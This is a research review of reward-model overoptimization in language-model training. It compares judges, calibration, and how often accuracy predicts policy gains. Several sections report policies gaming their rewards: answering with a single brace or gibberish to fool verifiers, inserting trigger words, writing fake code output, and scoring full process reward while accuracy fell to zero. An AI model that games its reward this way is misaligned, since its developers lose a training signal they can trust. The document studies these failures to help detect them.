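Measuring accuracy once, on a fixed set of answer pairs, and choosing the reward model that scores highest takes much less work than tracking a reward model during training, which requires repeated human labels, a large gold model or several proxies. Accuracy before training can identify poor reward models, but among good ones it only weakly predicts how much the policy will improve, and it doesn't predict when in training the improvement will end.

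### Two kinds of judge for story-writing policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, studies judges, which are language models that compare two answers, in this case short stories, and pick the better one instead of scoring each. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

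The gold judge then labeled about 21,800 pairs, and the team used these labels to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each size had a direct judge, which answers at once, and a reasoning judge, which writes out its reasoning first. The direct judges learned to imitate the gold labels, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the gold verdict. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on held-out Reddit stories more often than the direct judge did.

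The policies learned through online DPO (direct preference optimization). At each step the current policy writes two stories for a prompt, the proxy picks a winner w and a loser l, and training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × (log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − log[π(l)/π₀(l)]))

This makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, and β plays the same role as in the KL penalty. The proxy judged each pair in both orders, and the team dropped pairs on which the two verdicts canceled out. The policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts every 10 steps for about 460 steps, and the gold judge's comparisons gave each checkpoint an Elo rating.

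The table shows how far the best checkpoint trained by the direct judge was ahead of the best one trained by the reasoning judge.

| Policy size | Judge size | Direct judge's lead in gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
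| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate direct judge did better in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead of 126 points means the gold judge would prefer its policy's best stories about 67% of the time. The intervals account for chance in the comparisons but not in training, because the team trained only one policy per judge in each setting. Four of the settings also use the same two 4B judges, so the table contains fewer than eight independent tests.

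Large differences in accuracy did matter. Training raised the 4B reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, and the best gold rating of a 4B policy trained against it rose from 542 to 803.

### A peak that the starting accuracy doesn't reveal

That policy's rating from the gold judge reached 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same period, its rating from the proxy judge that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,971. By these ratings, the gold judge would prefer the earlier checkpoint 85% of the time, while the proxy would prefer the later one 72% of the time. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because ratings of single checkpoints are noisy, and ten steps before the end the policy's gold rating was still 577.

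The timing of the peak depended on the policy. With the 4B reasoning judge, an 8B policy peaked around step 130, the 4B policy around step 320, and the two smaller policies near the end of training. The judge's accuracy before training was the same in all four runs, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop.

The team also tested copies of the 4B reasoning judge saved every 50 steps of its own training. Their accuracy rose steadily from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300. Yet training with the step-250 judge produced a better policy than training with the step-300 judge. This may be chance, because the comparison again rests on single runs, but it shows that a small gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy.

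### How far to trust the gold judge

The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as in whether they reason, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference. The gold judge is a more serious weakness, because nobody compared its verdicts on optimized stories with human judgments, and it answers directly, like the judges that did better. Raychev and his coauthors suggest that on unfamiliar stories, trained judges may increasingly share the preferences of the Qwen3 models they started from. If so, part of the direct judges' lead may come from preferences they share with the gold judge.

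A small test with another judge supports this concern. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared the best checkpoints in two of the settings, those with a 4B policy and either 4B or 14B judges. Based on the gold ratings, the direct judges' policies should win 69% and 82% of these comparisons. They won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40, or 52% overall, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. The team calls this inconclusive about which kind of judge is better. However, the interval excludes the 75% average expected from the gold ratings, so any advantage was much smaller under the new judge. Part of the shortfall is expected because the team had picked each checkpoint for its high gold rating.

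The team couldn't recover how often the proxy and the gold judge agreed on individual pairs during training, because the stored records didn't identify prompts and answers well enough to match their verdicts. Policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges. The larger loss could come from a faster fall in agreement or from more damaging errors.

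Two judges that make the same number of errors can affect the policy very differently. Reversing one verdict changes the DPO update by β times the gradient of the difference between the two stories' log-probabilities under the policy, so the damage depends on the pair. Mistakes about nearly identical stories do little harm, but a judge that repeatedly favors the same flaw keeps pushing the policy toward it.

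### How much overoptimization a given accuracy predicts

Wen and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and results more systematically. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy against the proxy, then divided the gain in gold score by the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly. The rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 0.75 for best-of-n with n = 1,280, and 0.61 for PPO.

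If the proxy differs from the gold model only by independent normal noise, the earlier formulas turn accuracy into the share of any gain in proxy score that is real:

real share of the gain = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 1/2))

An accuracy of 60% implies that 10% of the gain is real. An accuracy of 70% implies 35%, 80% implies 65%, and 90% implies 90%.

The best-of-n results followed this trend only loosely, with clear outliers. The gold score hardly fell for any proxy with one gold model, however hard the team optimized, but it fell for nearly all proxies, including those with similar accuracy, with another gold model whose own training data had 15% of the labels reversed. Wen and colleagues conclude that the second case involves more than noise. The cause could be a high-scoring but unreliable group of answers, like the one in Khalaf and colleagues' artificial experiment.

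Taking the test answers from the model that the team will optimize raised the correlation between accuracy and outcome from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. The increase for PPO may be due to chance, because the correlation was only 0.48 in another test with the same reward models and no KL penalty. The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, the most informative test pairs contained one of the best answers and a middling one, presumably because optimization makes good answers more common. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor answers predicted results better.

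### Accuracy ignores the size of score differences

Accuracy depends only on how the proxy ranks answers, but most reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score differences. For the idealized optimizer described earlier, the average gold score rises at a rate equal to the covariance of the two scores, which is

correlation × spread of gold scores × spread of proxy scores

A proxy reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train the policy slowly if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

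In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient training needs time at least proportional to V^(−1/3) to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, where V is the variance of the proxy's scores over the starting policy's answers. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten. The same bound applies to raising the average gold score, even if the proxy is perfectly accurate.

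The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with a published reward model called ArmoRM as the gold model. Five proxies were trained on different mixtures of answers from the starting policy and answers from an existing dataset. A sixth gave the gold model's scores compressed into a narrower range, which kept every ranking correct. All the reward models were put on a common overall scale before their variance was measured.

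| Reward model | Variance on the starting policy's answers | Accuracy on the starting policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% starting-policy pairs | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

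After one pass through the prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the starting policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative correlations are largely due to the squeezed reward model, which the team built to be accurate but slow. Among the five trained proxies, variance and accuracy on the starting policy's answers give the same ranking, so this experiment can't show which of the two mattered for ordinary reward models. Accuracy on the dataset's answers gives almost the reverse ranking. Proxies that were accurate only on the dataset's answers were poor for training the policy and tended to cause overoptimization. A developer who chose the proxy with the highest accuracy on the dataset would have picked the one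 that was least accurate on the policy's own answers.

The effect of variance also depends on how long training lasts. Early on, one proxy raised the gold score faster than the gold model itself did. In longer runs, the gold score leveled off sooner with proxies and sometimes declined. A less accurate proxy with well-separated scores can therefore work better in a short run, but not in a long one. Variance doesn't matter for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, so no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one there.

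### Errors that don't hurt the policy

Some errors even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give an example with three kinds of answer. The best answer has a true reward of 1 and the starting policy writes it 5% of the time. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. All other answers have a reward of −1. In a simplified policy, training raises an answer's log-odds at a rate equal to

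probability × (reward − average reward)

The average reward at the start is 0, so this rate is 0.05 for the best answer and 0.40 for the mediocre one. The policy first settles on the mediocre answer and can take a very long time to leave it. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average drops to −0.9. The rate becomes 0.095 for the best answer and −0.05 for the mediocre one, and the policy moves straight to the best answer. The proxy is now less accurate, since it gives mediocre and bad answers the same score, but the policy learns the best answer faster.

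Other errors make little difference, because an answer that scores below the current average for the policy's answers generally becomes less likely, however wrong its score is. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average.

Shang and colleagues trained four small policies against each of 13 public reward models, with three runs per combination and ArmoRM as the gold model. They measured accuracy on prompts from the policy's training data and on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from mostly unpublished user prompts. Most of its questions have one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Shang and colleagues' figures for each reward model give the following rank correlations between accuracy and the gain in gold score.

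| Policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicted the outcome best, but still not well. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write didn't consistently improve the prediction. RewardBench 2 was the worst predictor. With OLMo, the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score produced the smallest gain of all 13.

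Even when accuracy correlates weakly with the outcome, picking the wrong reward model may make little difference. With Qwen3, ten of the 13 reward models produced gains between 2.18 and 2.26, so their order is partly chance, and the choice among them changed the gain by at most 0.08.

However, a reward model with high accuracy on the training prompts could still make a policy worse. A 1.8-billion-parameter model from the InternLM family had the sixth-highest accuracy on those prompts, at 82.8%, and gave OLMo its largest gain. But it lowered the 1B Llama policy's gold score by 1.9 points, and the trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's in fewer than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. This reward model had the second-lowest accuracy on RewardBench 2, which would have been some warning, but the model with the lowest accuracy there produced the second-largest gain for both OLMo and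 the 3B Llama policy.

### Why benchmark studies reach different conclusions

Malik and colleagues view their benchmark, RewardBench 2, more favorably. Across more than 100 reward models, they report that its scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results, but for PPO they claim only that the scores are a helpful signal. The closer match with best-of-n is unsurprising, because the benchmark has the reward model choose one answer out of four, which is a small case of best-of-n. Malik and colleagues also found that PPO results can be much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, and they warn against simply choosing the reward model with the highest score. Shang and colleagues often paired models from different families, which may explain part of the disagreement.

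Human votes also cast doubt on benchmark rankings. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model against each of several reward models and had Chatbot Arena users compare the resulting models. Among top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results. People judged these results, so a gold model's errors can't explain the reversal.

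The correlation also depends on how widely accuracy varies among the reward models in a study. When Wen and colleagues compared reward models trained on different amounts of data, whose accuracies were close together, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well than it did for models of different sizes. This is range restriction again, applied to reward models instead of answers. If accuracy has a correlation of 0.61 with results across a wide range of reward models, the earlier formula gives only 0.25 among candidates whose accuracies are a third as spread out. Developers usually choose among candidates that already score well, where the correlation is likely to be weakest.

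Range restriction can weaken a correlation but not reverse it, so the negative results need another explanation, such as differences between policies, or reward models that were tuned to do well on the benchmark. Small samples may also contribute. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlations of three benchmarks with PPO results were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and with so few, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

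An older claim that moderately accurate reward models work best also needs caution. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found this pattern when they trained T5 policies on three question-answering tasks. But the models that judged the results were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the most accurate reward models used in training. The team also picked the best results from many combinations of accuracy and training length, which favors lucky runs.

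In larger systems, judges with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against two judges with comparable scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on separate tests while the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that RewardBench scores tracked their quality overall, but that a higher-scoring model didn't necessarily produce a better policy. Training against the 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, whereas answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

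Developers can still use benchmark accuracy to drop weak reward models. For the rest, a short training run with the intended policy is a better test because it exposes behavior, such as increasingly long answers, that a fixed set of answers can't reveal. A reward model that looks good early may still fail later, as the 4B reasoning judge did after step 320, so developers need gold judgments throughout the full run to know when to stop.

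## Tasks with an answer key: checking the reward at every training step

On mathematics and other tasks with an answer key, experimenters can check the reward at every training step with almost no extra work. A learned judge scores each answer without seeing the key, while a program compares the same answer with the key and logs the result. Every answer the policy writes therefore also tests the judge. In one closely tracked run, the judge stayed reliable for 100 steps. Other learned judges have failed sooner, or only after several hundred steps.

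### How a judge's decision becomes a probability

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* comes from FuturixAI, which built the judge that the paper tests. The judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an extra output layer trained for making decisions. Given a problem and an answer, it is used to classify the final answer as correct or incorrect. The output layer assigns each option a probability in a single pass, without generating any text, and the two probabilities sum to 100%.

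The order of the options can sway a language model, so the judge decides twice, with the options in opposite orders, and the team averages the two probabilities. It then converts the average p into the reward:

reward = σ(a × log[p/(1 − p)] + b)

Here a stretches or compresses the judge's confidence, and b shifts it up or down. The team fitted both once, to 1,024 labeled answers from four other language models, and then kept them fixed at a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. With these values, a raw probability of 80% becomes a reward of 0.71, and 50% becomes 0.36.

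For comparison, the team used an ordinary judge built on the same model, with the same prompt and the same two corrections. This judge gets its probability from how likely the model is to write each option's letter next (a "softmax" readout). It needed a larger correction, which turns a raw probability of 0.80 into 0.55.

### 25,600 answers in 100 steps

The policy was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. At each step it generated eight answers to each of 32 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, for a total of 25,600 answers over 100 steps. Each judge supplied the reward in a separate run.

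| | Decision model | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average reward minus share of answers correct | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Right answer scores above wrong one, across all problems | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Only right answer in a group of eight scores highest | 59.3% | 52.3% |

Of these measures, the team tracked only the gap between reward and truth over the run, and it stayed flat. With a Brier score of 0.077, a ten-step average of the gap has a standard error of about 0.005 if the answers are independent. Answers to the same problem aren't fully independent, but a drift of 0.05 would still very likely have been noticeable.

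A flat average doesn't prove that the ranking stayed accurate during training, and the ranking figures pool the whole run, so they can't show whether it changed. The 95.6% also includes comparisons between answers to different problems, so part of it can come from telling easy problems from hard ones. The last row, where guessing would score 12.5%, is closer to the ranking that training depends on.

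The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. It reached 76.9% with rewards from the answer key, 75.5% with the softmax judge and 72.8% with random rewards. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be chance. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so neither judge could rank right answers above wrong ones. A judge that scores every answer too low by the same amount does no harm, because the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward.

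The answer key isn't perfect. The team used a rule-based checker, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that the same kind of checker missed about 5% of another model's correct answers to MATH problems. If it missed the same share here, the policy was a few percentage points more accurate than the log shows, and the judge was more cautious than the log shows.

### Why the judge was cautious on some problems and overconfident on others

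Only 36% of the answers used for calibration were right. The policy did better on its training problems, solving more than two thirds of them in at least half of its attempts before training began. Suppose that 70% of the policy's answers are right, and that a judge separates right from wrong equally well in both settings. By Bayes' rule, a stated probability of 50% should then be 81%, so the probabilities from a judge that keeps its old calibration will look too low.

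The judge instead overestimated the policy's answers when the team trained a policy for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that it usually failed. Only 17% of the answers were right, but the judge gave them an average probability of 28%. By the same rule, a stated 50% should have been 27%. The judge was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 89% of the time. It gave a probability above 50% to about 65% of the right answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones, so only about 58% of the answers it rated above 50% were right.

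The share of wrong answers that the judge favored didn't grow during the run, so the policy wasn't learning to exploit the judge. The judge's probabilities were wrong for this mix of answers. As a policy improves, a frozen calibration can go out of date in the same way, even if the judge can still tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether 100 steps is long enough

The team set the KL penalty at 0.001 but doesn't report KL distance, so readers can't compare this run with others by how far the policy moved. Its test answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average, about as much as in training with the answer key, which suggests that the policy did move. But the run used at most 3,200 of the 5,584 training problems, less than one full pass.

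A small policy can find an easy loophole within a hundred steps. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two policies on arithmetic, one of them a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and checked 256 answers at every step. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right number, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50.

Rare loopholes take longer to show up. In an idealized example, suppose one answer in a million contains a trick that fools the judge on any problem, and each training step multiplies the odds of the trick by 1.1. The trick stays below 1% of answers for the first 97 steps. Once it reaches 10%, it takes only 46 more steps to reach 90%. A 100-step run would end just before the failure became visible. In practice the wait could be longer, because the policy can't learn a trick until it happens to write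 an answer that uses it.

Chance also affects the results, and the team trained only one policy with each reward. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten runs against the same yes-or-no judge collapsed on MATH, mostly to empty answers and within about 170 steps.

Finally, the judge was about 15 times as large as the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe another judge without access to reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. They didn't measure this during reinforcement learning, but it is a reason to doubt that a result for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy would hold for a much larger one. The run is good evidence that this judge has no common, easily learned loophole on MATH problems, but it provides little evidence about rare loopholes.

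### Two reward models that failed quickly

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two such models on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps while accuracy dropped to 0%. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%.

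Accuracy could not fall much because the policy solved almost none of these problems at the start. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. Most groups of answers probably contained no right answer, and any difference in reward within such a group is unrelated to correctness. The FuturixAI judge also did worse on problems that its policy usually failed, though by much less.

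The way developers combine the step scores also affects how soon training fails. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared two rules using their own process reward model. The usual rule adds up the scores, so 20 mediocre steps worth 0.5 each earn 10 points, while three good steps worth 0.9 each earn 2.7. Training with this rule collapsed at the very beginning. The policies learned to write high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem. The other rule scores a solution by its worst step, which gives these two solutions 0.5 and 0.9. Training with that rule performed about as well as training on an answer key.

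Scoring an answer by its worst step isn't a complete safeguard. Tiwari and colleagues used that rule with the Qwen reward model, the one that failed within 100 training steps. An answer that makes no mathematical claims contains no wrong step, so it can get a perfect score. Cheng and colleagues also saw policies shorten their answers to a single step, and changed how they calculated the baseline to prevent it.

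### A verifier that failed after 450 steps

*From Accuracy to Robustness* studied verifiers, which compare a model's answer with the reference answer. Rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, with precision above 99% on most datasets, but they rejected more correct answers when stronger models wrote them. On general science questions, one widely used verifier recognized only 47% of the correct answers.

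To recover the missed answers, the team asked a language model to reconsider every answer that the rules rejected. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with the combined reward, and at each checkpoint GPT-4o judged new answers to 1,000 training problems. GPT-4o's judgments closely matched human ones (Cohen's κ = 0.93). The table gives precision and recall on the rejected answers, averaged over four datasets, and the training result on one of those datasets.

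| Second judge | Precision | Recall | When the reward parted from GPT-4o's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| General 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | Not during the run |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 0.73 | 0.62 | About step 450 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.86 | No separation reported |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | Not during the run; gap at most 0.004 |

Fine-tuning made the first model more accurate on fixed answers but easier to exploit. Around step 450, the reward it gave rose sharply, and GPT-4o's scores later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. The reward and GPT-4o's scores diverged at about step 400 on a second mathematics dataset and at about step 200 on general science, where the gap grew to roughly 0.2.

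By step 450 the policy had written about 3.7 million answers, since each step used 1,024 problems with eight answers each. That is 144 times as many as in the whole FuturixAI run. Steps are a poor unit for comparing runs when batch sizes differ this much.

The team recommends discriminative verifiers such as xVerify, which give a verdict directly, over generative ones, which write out their reasoning first and whose own text can lead them to a wrong verdict. In separate tests with nonsense answers, xVerify was fooled much less often. But the general 1.5B model and general-verifier also write out their reasoning, and the policies didn't exploit them. The team suggests that its policies were too weak to find the general model's flaws. Verifiers that write out their reasoning seem to give a policy more to exploit, but the policy won't necessarily succeed.

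The FuturixAI judge and the softmax judge also give their verdicts directly. Neither showed signs of exploitation, so better calibration can't explain why the decision model wasn't exploited in that comparison.

### Gradual and sudden onset

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) paired right and wrong answers from the current policy and counted how often a process reward model scored the right one higher. A frozen reward model started with high accuracy and gradually lost it, while one updated throughout training with answer-key labels became more accurate. The pairs come only from problems that the policy solves some of the time, so these problems may have become harder during training, but that wouldn't explain why the updated model improved.

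Majority voting also tends to fail gradually. The policy answers each problem many times, and its most common answer serves as the key. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained this way at first matched one trained on the real answer key. Then the policy's test scores and the reward's agreement with the real key fell, while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

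The share of correct rewards falls gradually because training makes popular wrong answers more common, at a different pace on each problem. Suppose that 20% of the policy's answers to a problem agree on the same wrong number, 10% are right, and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. The majority vote wrongly rewards the 20% and wrongly rejects the 10%, but it correctly rejects the other 70%. Once training has raised the share of answers giving the popular wrong number to 90%, at least 90% of the rewards are wrong. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% over some 260 steps.

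Sudden failures tend to come from tricks that work on any problem, such as an empty answer or a single symbol. Once the policy finds one, it can use it on every problem, so the average moves all at once. Including the answer key in the reward probably helps prevent this. The process reward model whose decline was gradual supplied only part of the reward, and the answer key supplied the rest. But even a rule-based verifier can cause a sudden collapse. One such collapse took no more than five updates, and Cheng and colleagues traced it to long, repetitive answers that the verifier had marked correct.

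A trick does less damage if the policy can use it and still solve the problem. Egashira and colleagues built checkers that passed any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy added it to mostly sound solutions, and its real accuracy leveled off below that of a policy trained with a correct checker. The policy wrote imitation code with invented output when the word was "python", and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

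The checkers' error rates before training didn't predict these outcomes. Two checkers accepted near misses, one on either side of the right number and the other on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse policies, probably because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

Using a perfect checker at one training step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it at half the steps. Even then, the policies usually kept the trick and combined it with correct solutions.

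### From correct answers to preferred ones

Unlike preference labels, which compare two answers, correctness labels apply to one answer at a time, so checking eight answers yields 16 ranked pairs if four are right. The labels also stay clear-cut as the policy changes, even when a right answer and a wrong one look similar, whereas two good summaries may become too close in quality for people to rank. A fall in agreement on right-and-wrong pairs is therefore harder to attribute to near-ties, though the problems may also become harder.

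The most useful measure from the FuturixAI run was the gap between the average reward and the actual share of correct answers. It has no direct equivalent for preferences, because the zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary. When the team treated the scores of a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs as probabilities of being correct, the predicted rate was 90% on a set of answers where the true rate was 47%. Developers could instead compare predicted and actual win rates on pairs from the current policy, but they would need new human labels at every checkpoint.

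Skill at judging single answers doesn't fully carry over to preference pairs. The decision model judged correctness better than the preference-trained model on a set of single answers, with a Brier score of 0.184 against 0.217 (lower is better). On RM-Bench, which consists of preference pairs, the preference-trained model did better, with 0.079 against 0.160.

Without new labels, calibration on mathematics also lowered the decision model's calibration error on some other tasks with checkable answers (general knowledge, instruction following, graduate-level science and code). Code remained a weak point, as answers that the judge originally rated above 90% were right only 74% of the time. Refitting the two numbers on 100 labeled programs lowered the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. All of these tests used fixed answers, not a policy in training.

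Open-ended tasks also have loopholes, and policies find them on a similar timescale. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers planted eight biases in judges that scored answers against rubrics. Policies exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps. In another, on medical questions, the undeserved share of rubric points newly awarded by a weak judge rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78% of prompts. The stronger judge applied the rubric reliably, but the rubric omitted much of what made an answer good.
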